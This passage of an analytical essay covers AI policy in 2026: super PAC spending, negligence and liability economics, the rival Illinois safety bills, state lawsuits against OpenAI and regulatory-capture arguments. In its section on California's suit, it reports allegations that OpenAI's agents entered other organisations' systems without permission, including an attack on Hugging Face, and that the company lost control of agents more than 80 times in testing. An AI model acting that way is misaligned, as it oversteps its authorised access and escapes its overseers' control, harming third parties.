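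There isn't much evidence that the money decided that vote. Bores lost even though his supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin report that the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The campaign also mobilised safety advocates, who gave more money to groups on their side.

Super PACs' advertisements don't always tell voters which policies the groups want. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements supported Chris Gober, a Republican running in Texas, and discussed American technology investment and competition with China. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that the advertisement didn't mention AI directly. Such an advertisement may help elect a legislator who is grateful to the group, but his victory isn't evidence that voters agreed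 with the group about AI.

### The November results

The two networks spent most of their money in primaries. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised by HR NEWS, found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by the end of October.

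Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives a lower figure for Leading the Future, $27.38 million, but that covers only the primaries, and the $54 million probably includes issue advertising and other costs.

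Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, since many of its candidates were in safe seats. Most of the candidates it supported in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The worst loss was in South Carolina, where the group's Republican arm and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham.

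The election of Wiener and of Manny Rutinel, who had written a major AI law in Colorado, was good news for Public First, but several of the Republicans it supported lost. Democrats did very well everywhere that night, and two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, so candidates who favoured regulation would probably have gained seats without Public First's money.

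The results also cast some doubt on the idea that Anthropic was buying allies. Public First had spent $15 million on Bores and given $3 million to a group supporting Wiener, but both men still attacked Anthropic's draft bill in October, three weeks before Wiener's election. They had supported strict rules before Public First spent the money, and the spending evidently didn't make them defer to the company. Anthropic may benefit from having more people in Congress who want to regulate AI, but it can't count on them to pass the rules it prefers.

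Leading the Future has also spent money on politicians who support AI regulation. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. It spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its biggest beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails" after winning.

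However, opponents of regulation need much less from their allies than supporters do. A new federal law has to pass both houses and avoid a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, mentioned the 60 votes when he commented on the results. A few legislators could protect the group's donors by delaying a bill or asking for one more exemption, without having to publicly oppose AI safety.

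## Managing legal liability

Protection from lawsuits would be an especially valuable exemption for an AI company. Most of a developer's legal exposure comes from general law that long predates AI. People harmed by a product can sue its developer for negligence, and a state attorney general can sue the developer for misleading the public. Both kinds of plaintiff would want to see the company's safety research, and the company's own lawyers may want to show it to the court.

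### What a safety test proves in court

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, wrote the idea as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution for which

B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, a developer is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would have prevented, and L is the loss from that accident. Suppose a filter for dangerous biology questions costs $5 million and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of $20 billion in harm. P × L is $20 million, which is more than the filter costs, so a developer that goes without it is negligent under the formula. Juries rarely do this calculation, and nobody knows P for a catastrophe that has never happened, but lawyers still argue about the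 same quantities.

A developer's safety staff test for the probability of harm, describe in their framework the losses the company was worried about, and know what a better filter would cost. All of this can become evidence. If they tested thoroughly, found little risk and recorded their reasons, a later accident will look more like bad luck. If they found a serious risk and the company launched anyway, the plaintiff can use the company's own estimate of that risk. A published framework helps a company that followed it, but it also gives the plaintiff a standard that the company itself called reasonable.

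Watching for misuse creates the same difficulty. A company that finds a threat in its users' chats has to decide whether to call the police. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

To limit liability, a cautious lawyer might advise researchers to report a worrying result by telephone, or advise executives to promise "appropriate safeguards" instead of naming a test score. Lawyers might also take charge of the research. US law generally keeps confidential what a client tells a lawyer in order to get legal advice, so a company can more easily withhold a study that its lawyers commissioned than one that its scientists started. The protection doesn't cover the underlying facts, and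 copying a lawyer into an email doesn't make a test score confidential. A lawyer who commissions a study also helps decide which questions it covers.

Not knowing about a danger may not protect a developer from liability, because courts consider what a reasonable developer would have known as well as what this one knew. Most big developers now test whether their models can help with biological weapons, so one that skipped the test would have trouble arguing that the danger was unforeseeable. Voluntary frameworks may therefore raise the standard of care even for companies that never published one.

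US courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to repairs the defendant made after an accident, partly because defendants might otherwise leave the hazard in place. No equivalent general rule stops a plaintiff from using a test done before the accident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends targeted legal protections (safe harbours) for good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established good practice to qualify, and the protection should not leave victims with nobody to sue.

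There is little evidence that fear of lawsuits makes AI companies vaguer or quieter. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside tests that use confidential information. The public rarely learns whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Companies therefore have the opportunity to hide bad results, but they could do so to avoid embarrassment or protect trade secrets as well as to limit liability. OpenAI's statement that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with an advisory group could reflect legal caution, but it could also reflect executives' desire for flexibility.

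A little evidence, however, suggests that lawyers do not tightly control OpenAI's research. California's attorney general served the company with an investigative subpoena in October 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The next month, OpenAI still published the research on supervision that the state now uses against it. Lawyers with tight control would probably have stopped or delayed that report, though OpenAI's lawyers might have stopped others.

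### When the harm is larger than the company

The threat of a negligence suit makes a company careful only to the extent that it expects to pay. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a $300 million precaution would remove the risk. The precaution is worth buying because the expected loss is $1 billion.

But the developer is worth only $100 billion. After the catastrophe it would go bankrupt, and its victims could collect no more than that. The precaution would cost its shareholders $300 million and save them an expected loss of 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million, so the company declines it. The remaining $900 million of expected loss falls on other people.

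Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a defendant that can't pay a court judgment in full is shielded from the rest of it. A stricter legal standard doesn't solve the problem, because a company that had to pay for every accident, whether or not it was careless, still couldn't pay more than it had.

With these numbers, a developer would buy the precaution only if the company were worth more than $300 billion. Anthropic was raising money at a reported valuation of $900 billion in May 2026, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. At that value, the same risk would cost shareholders an expected $900 million, so they should want the precaution. The largest developers therefore have more reason for care than the example suggests. Victims of a catastrophe might still go unpaid, because a valuation rests largely on future sales, and much of it would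 disappear long before a court awarded damages.

Insurance could close part of the gap. If the law required the company to carry $500 billion of cover, the insurer's expected loss would be $500 million, and it could refuse to write the policy until the company bought the $300 million precaution. This works only if insurers will sell such cover and can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests about exclusions for AI risks, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover.

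The limited-assets problem also supports rules that apply before anything goes wrong, because a company that couldn't pay for a disaster could still pay a fine for skipping a test. However, a $1 million fine alone won't persuade a company to spend $300 million to avoid it.

### The rival Illinois bills

Illinois legislators filed two bills about AI catastrophes on consecutive days in February 2026. OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic backed SB 3261.

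SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have exempted a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer met certain conditions. The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The exemption would have covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing.

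A developer qualified only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at release. The publishing conditions did not apply if the developer saw no reason to expect the new model to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could instead accept the European Union's requirements or agree to let a federal agency test its models.

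The shield would have removed liability for ordinary carelessness in the cases with the largest losses. The $100 billion developer's share of a $1 billion expected loss would have fallen from $100 million to almost nothing, as long as skipping the precaution was careless and not reckless. The threshold was also odd, because a developer could have owed damages for carelessly enabling an attack that injured 99 people but not one that injured 100. Since recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, a developer could have lost its protection because of an alarming test result.

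An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that SB 3444's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The company also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework. Before SB 3444, OpenAI had mostly opposed bills that could make AI companies liable, according to a Wired passage reproduced in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026).

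Two legal scholars criticized the approach. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that companies doing highly dangerous things are typically liable whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection in exchange for very little.

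Anthropic's head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since the shield didn't cover smaller harms or reckless conduct. The shield would have protected Anthropic too, so opposing it is some evidence that the company meant what it said about accountability. The evidence is modest because the experts Munis interviewed thought the bill was unlikely to pass anyway.

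Anthropic's preferred bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would not have shielded anyone from liability. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and follow them, and barred them from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. To counter the incentive to write vague promises, it would also have required an auditor to list each year any part of the plan that was too unclear to tell whether the company had complied.

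This bill would have required large chatbot providers to plan for the risk of a model causing a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, publish summaries of their assessments, and report deaths and injuries. The attorney general could have sought penalties from providers that didn't comply, but families would have gained no new right to sue over the harm itself. The bill was therefore narrower than Munis describes, since he writes that it would have made developers liable for such harm.

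In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that OpenAI did not support the "liability safe harbor" in SB 3444. She said the company had backed the bill for its coordinated approach to safety and had been "silent" on that provision, as Transformer reported. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill, because developers had to write the protocols and reports only to qualify for the safe harbor. Without that provision, the bill would have required almost nothing. The sponsor had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

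SB 3444 never got out of committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). SB 3261 developed into SB 315, which both companies endorsed. It passed the House unanimously and the Senate with only five votes against, the Daily Herald reports. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

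| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company support | OpenAI, which later rejected the shield | Anthropic | Both |
| Shield from liability | Yes, for critical harms | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Not among the violations that carry penalties |
| Outside audit | Optional | Annual, and must list unclear promises | Annual, with no requirement to list unclear promises |
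| Maximum penalty for a large developer | None for ignoring its own protocol | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Result | Stayed in committee | Developed into SB 315 | Law |

Under the final text of SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly, an auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result. Injured people can't sue for breaches of SB 315, but the law doesn't limit their existing rights, so they can still bring an ordinary negligence case. OpenAI ended up supporting a law that preserves the liability its earlier bill would have removed.

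### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A safety promise on a company's website is usually not a contract with the public, so people normally can't sue over a broken one unless some other law gives it legal force.

Consumer protection law bans deceptive claims. A state generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead ordinary customers about something important to them. In many states, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. The claim must be specific enough to be false, as "We test every model for biological misuse before release" is. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes a statement by Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that their "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". It is hard to think of evidence that would prove this false. Courts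 often dismiss such statements as puffery, meaning boasts that no sensible customer relies on. A company therefore takes less legal risk when it makes a grand statement than when it tells customers something specific and useful.

Promises about the future are harder to enforce than claims about the present. If a company that signed the White House Accord failed to hire its auditor by 31 December, that alone would not show deception, since plans change. The company would face more legal risk if it had never intended to hire an auditor, or if it told customers in January that one was already at work.

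Securities law similarly forbids a company to mislead people about important facts when it sells them shares. In an ordinary fraud suit, investors have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. Investors who buy in a public offering don't have to prove intent if the offering document contains an important misstatement. A document warning that models "could" escape a test environment might be misleading if they already had. Regulators can also sue. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX.

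Consumer and securities claims of this kind mainly concern whether the company's statements were accurate. A developer that openly admits that its safeguards are weak has not deceived its customers or shareholders, though someone it injures could still sue for negligence.

SB 53 enforces promises more directly, because California can penalise a large developer for breaking its framework even if nobody relied on it. Illinois will do the same, and will also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. But the penalties for broken promises cover only what a company puts in its framework, not everything its executives say in interviews. A company can also drop a promise by changing its framework, though according to Levi and colleagues, Illinois will require it to publish any material change and a justification within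 30 days.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general are using consumer law against OpenAI's safety claims. On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that the eight states did not wait for federal AI rules.

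The states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). They also allege that it misled users about the adequacy of its safety testing while weakening safeguards to make money, as Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports. According to the complaints, ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged suicide. To prove deception, the states will need to identify what OpenAI told the public and show that it was misleading, because proof that ChatGPT hurt someone would not be enough.

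Several of the requested remedies go well beyond advertising. Arkansas wants a court to stop tests of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports another demand, which would restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values. It would be strange for a state court to settle that question in a consumer protection case, and a judge may well decline.

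OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving its protections, which include parental controls and reminders to take a break. The company also offered to work with states on industry-wide policies. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, so some of the allegations may concern safeguards it has since replaced. The states reply that adding safeguards doesn't show the chatbot is now safe enough. New protections also don't change whether earlier statements were misleading.

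California's suit of 16 November is mostly about what happened during OpenAI's own tests. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents into other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The nuisance claim does not depend on OpenAI having promised anything.

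Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". The number came from OpenAI, which had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In October OpenAI had said that its review of misbehaving models had so far found nothing comparable to the July attack. Both this and the count of more than 80 could be true if most of the incidents were minor.

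OpenAI's public statements about the Hugging Face attack may also help the state. The company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence of what highly capable agents can do "without proper safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times. A plaintiff's lawyer will probably treat this as an admission that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's lawyers can answer that a company trying to deceive the public would not have published such statements. Pusateri said that other labs face the same challenge, and that since the attack OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions.

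No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law in any of these cases. California is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. Each defendant would owe at most $200,000 if a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but up to $2.5 billion if the judge instead counted each customer misled by a false safety claim and there were a million of them. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it develops and tests models. The changes to testing could matter more than the money because they would apply to every new model OpenAI trained.

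## Safety as a selling point and as a burden on rivals

To win their consumer protection cases, the states suing OpenAI will have to show that its safety claims mattered to customers. If customers care about safety, a developer can win business by being safer than its rivals, or by seeming safer. It can also gain from a safety law that costs its rivals more. David Sacks has long accused Anthropic of wanting such laws. Other critics think AI companies want laws too weak to cost anyone much.

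### Whether trust wins customers

A hospital that buys an AI system can't easily test whether the system will leak patient records or obey instructions hidden in an email, so it has to rely partly on what it knows about the developer. A developer with a good record might therefore charge more, or win a contract over a rival whose model is just as capable.

Customers mostly pay for safety that protects them. A hospital has good reason to pay for a model that keeps records private. It has much less reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger from using the same model to make a weapon, since the hospital is no more likely to be attacked than anyone else. So even if being trusted helps a company sell its models, customers will probably reward reliability and privacy more than protection against catastrophes.

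Some of the evidence comes from government contracts. In a statement in October 2025, Amodei said that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement to develop prototypes for national security. Claude was also running on classified networks and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Anthropic was offering it across the federal government for $1. The contracts don't show why these customers chose Anthropic. Customers with secrets to protect need a supplier they trust, but a $1 price would be attractive from any supplier. The Pentagon also signed agreements worth up to $200 million with OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI that summer, so it evidently wasn't buying only from the company that talked most about safety. It later blacklisted Anthropic in their dispute over military uses of Claude.

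Anthropic's annualized sales rose from $7 billion in October 2025 to $65 billion by August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, attributes the growth partly to strong demand for the company's coding tools. These sales show that a company can constantly warn about catastrophe and still sell a great deal of software. But the warnings may have had nothing to do with the sales, since programmers could simply have liked the product.

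A better test would compare a developer's sales before and after a safety failure with its rivals' sales over the same months. The attack on Hugging Face would be a natural case to study, but developers released new models so often in 2026 that the attack's effect would be hard to isolate.

Trust also depends on how the rest of the industry behaves. In August 2026 Amodei blamed the public's poor opinion of AI on "a crisis of trust" and said no marketing campaign would fix it. If one company's accident makes hospitals wary of every chatbot, careful developers lose sales too. That gives them a commercial reason to want careless rivals regulated, even if the regulation costs everyone the same.

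### Raising rivals' costs

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even when its own costs rise too. The rivals have to charge more or sell less, and the company takes some of their customers. This can be safer than a price war, in which a company loses money at first and may never recover it.

Safety rules can burden a company's smaller rivals because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs roughly the same lawyers, tests and reports whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, warned that calls for regulation from Google and OpenAI could entrench both companies for this reason, whatever their intentions. (Korinek has since joined the Anthropic Institute.) They noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar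 Pichai, had recommended the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, as a template for AI. Some analysts thought he liked it because it had been easier for large companies to comply with than for small ones.

Suppose a law costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 10 percent for one earning $100 million. If both have a 10 percent profit margin, the cost equals 1 percent of the large company's profit and all of the small company's. If the small company then closes and its customers all move to the large one, the large company gains $100 million in sales and $10 million in profit, which exactly covers its compliance cost. If three such companies close, the large company ends up $20 million a year better off than without the law.

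A threshold can prevent this. The table shows the same $10 million cost with and without an exemption for companies whose revenue is $500 million or less.

| Annual revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% of revenue | Nothing |
| $499 million | 2% | Nothing |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the exemption, the small company stays in business, and the large one pays $10 million without gaining any customers. But a company just above the threshold still pays twenty times as large a share of its revenue as the $10 billion company does. The exemption protects start-ups but not medium-sized challengers, and it gives a company with $499 million in sales a reason not to grow.

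### The thresholds in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both have an exemption of this kind, set at $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws count the revenue of a company's affiliates towards that figure, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act. A giant company therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

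Companies whose models fall below SB 53's computing threshold have no duties under these parts of the law. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents, not mislead people about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. It doesn't have to write a safety framework or send the state any summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The law's findings state the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". New York also applies some of its requirements to smaller frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

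According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original bill instead covered companies that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A start-up with rich investors and no sales could have met that test. Under the revenue test it escapes the heavier duties, even though it could probably afford them and its model might be as dangerous as anyone else's. California's legislators evidently saw the problem, because they also wrote in the findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that this may require another law.

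Computing thresholds also tend to cover more companies over time. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that today's frontier soon becomes ordinary, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply. The revenue test in both laws mostly prevents this. California also requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes.

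### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that wants a rule to burden its rivals rarely has to argue for it alone. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described the alliance behind laws in the American South banning Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could help the bootleggers while citing only the Baptists' reasons.

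In the usual Baptists-and-bootleggers account of AI regulation, safety advocates are the Baptists and Anthropic is the bootlegger. Both supported SB 53, but that doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive, because a sincere company and a cynical one could both have endorsed the bill. If they were equally likely to do so, the endorsement isn't evidence of either motive. A company can also want both safer AI and an advantage over its rivals, and its employees may disagree about which matters more.

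A company trying to shut down start-ups would want the law to cover them, but Amodei said that Anthropic supported SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and had proposed an early version of it. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic did not support the bill in order to shut down start-ups. It doesn't prove that the company's motives were pure, since the exemption also made the bill easier to pass.

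Safety advocates, though allied with Anthropic, attacked the federal bill it circulated in 2026, mostly because they thought it was too weak and wanted stricter state laws to survive. This is also some evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to burden its rivals, since a company with that aim could have asked for much more.

### The accusation against Anthropic

Sacks made his best-known accusation on 14 October 2025, in reply to a post by Jack Clark. He accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that he also said the company had kept Democratic-aligned staff to lobby for President Biden's old AI agenda.

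Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei replied at greater length that month. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, that tens of thousands used its models, and that harming them would make no sense. He preferred a single federal standard but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

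The point about customers is valid but limited. Anthropic gains when a start-up builds an accounting tool on Claude, but it might well also gain if a start-up training a competitor to Claude failed. SB 53's threshold is a better answer to that concern than Anthropic's customer list. Sacks's claim about the "frenzy" is also hard to believe. Pigman reports that dozens of states had introduced hundreds of AI proposals. No one company could plausibly be behind most of them.

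According to Kahn, the argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but said this was because powerful models need so much computing. Sacks then wrote that a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences, and that models would have to wait in line for approval while China moved ahead.

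In 2023, Vipra and Korinek reached a conclusion similar to Amodei's about market concentration. Training a leading model costs a lot and serving each extra customer costs little, so the market tends towards a few large companies even without regulation. If a company has to spend $1 billion on training, another $10 million for compliance probably won't keep it out of the market. A long wait for approval might keep it out, because a model can become outdated in months. Sacks's objection is therefore reasonable against a licensing system, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't make companies wait for approval.

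Kahn answered Sacks with a comparison to restaurants. Big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, although opening a restaurant is much cheaper than training a frontier model.

Nvidia, which supplies chips to most of the industry, made a narrower complaint in August 2025. Responding to Amodei's views, it told Fortune (2025) that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios (2026) in July that some companies, which he did not name, hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

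This complaint is harder to answer, because some safety rules would hurt developers of any size that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic runs Claude on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse. Ball notes that developers of open-weight models often can't monitor how people use them, and that users can remove the safeguards cheaply. A law that required monitoring would cost Anthropic little but might make it impossible to release a powerful open-weight model, and exempting companies with low revenue wouldn't help Nvidia or Meta. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for such models while dealing with their particular risks. Whether that is possible depends on the rule. SB 53, for example, doesn't prescribe monitoring and lets developers describe their own safeguards.

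Huang has his own business interests. The Business Times' *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic* points out that Nvidia could sell far more chips if many of Anthropic's rivals succeeded, while Anthropic needs customers to believe that Claude is worth paying extra for. Neither man's business interests show that his argument is wrong. Huang also accepts some control of AI. He told The New York Times that governments should apply existing laws, and that if labs really can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI face an antitrust suit over an agreement to slow the development of their models. The suit calls their plans "self-serving". When rivals slow down together, none of them loses customers to the others, so the agreement is easier to keep but also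 resembles a cartel.

Ball doubts that technology companies usually behave as Sacks describes. He wrote in 2025, before he joined OpenAI, that the industry had been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. His main example is Amazon, which grew by working around existing antitrust law instead of asking for new laws against its competitors. One company's history is weak evidence about a whole industry, but Pichai's praise for the GDPR doesn't refute Ball's claim, because the law already existed when he praised it.

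Ball still expects regulated companies to shape the rules, but he worries at least as much about other groups. Lawyers, doctors and teachers could ask a central AI regulator to require that a licensed human review any AI work that competes with theirs, which would raise AI companies' costs.

### Weak rules in place of strong ones

The opposite charge is that companies support a mild law to prevent a strict one. California's 2018 privacy law is an example. A property developer had paid for a ballot initiative, and legislators feared that voters would approve it. They hurriedly passed their own law to stop the initiative, using some language from lobbyists. Dickinson writes that industry groups tried to shape the bill rather than defeat it, and succeeded in softening it. Gizmodo reports that in the early 2020s technology companies got legislatures across the country to pass privacy laws the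 companies approved of.

The Californian law had some of both effects that critics of AI regulation fear. It was milder than the initiative, and the state itself expected small companies to bear a disproportionate share of the costs. Dickinson nevertheless accepts that the law meaningfully expanded people's rights. It also didn't delay stricter rules for long, because voters approved a tougher privacy law in 2020.

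A rule can burden small companies without restraining large ones if it requires a lot of paperwork and forbids very little. SB 53 mostly requires paperwork, but its threshold exempts small companies, so the criticism that it is weak fits better than the criticism that it protects large companies from competition. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047, and "very light-touch". New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first offence and from $30 million to $3 million for a repeat, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, $3 million is 0.03 percent of that revenue.

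Critics who argue that a weak law displaced a strong one need to show that the strong one could have passed. In the privacy case, the stronger measure was about to go on the ballot. In New York, the legislature had already passed the stricter RAISE Act when the governor insisted on changes. The argument is weaker for SB 53, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before, and the realistic alternative may have been no law.

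### When a weak safety rule makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how a weak safety rule can make a product less safe than no rule would. The model includes a regulator, a "generalist" company that builds a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist" company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine.

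The regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to share the revenue. Next, the generalist decides how safe to make its model, and then the specialist decides how much safety to add. If either company drops out, neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. If the companies split the revenue equally, their profits are

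generalist: ½ × final safety − (generalist's contribution)²

specialist: ½ × final safety − (specialist's contribution)²

With no regulation, each company contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, just below the level it already reaches, the generalist can contribute nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it complies, and the product ends up at 0.49.

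| Minimum safety level | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over how to split the revenue, safety still falls to 0.49. They prove that in this simple version, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue, there is always a minimum just below the unregulated level that backfires. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire. In a more complicated example with three specialists, where customers also pay for performance, a weak rule that applied only to the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

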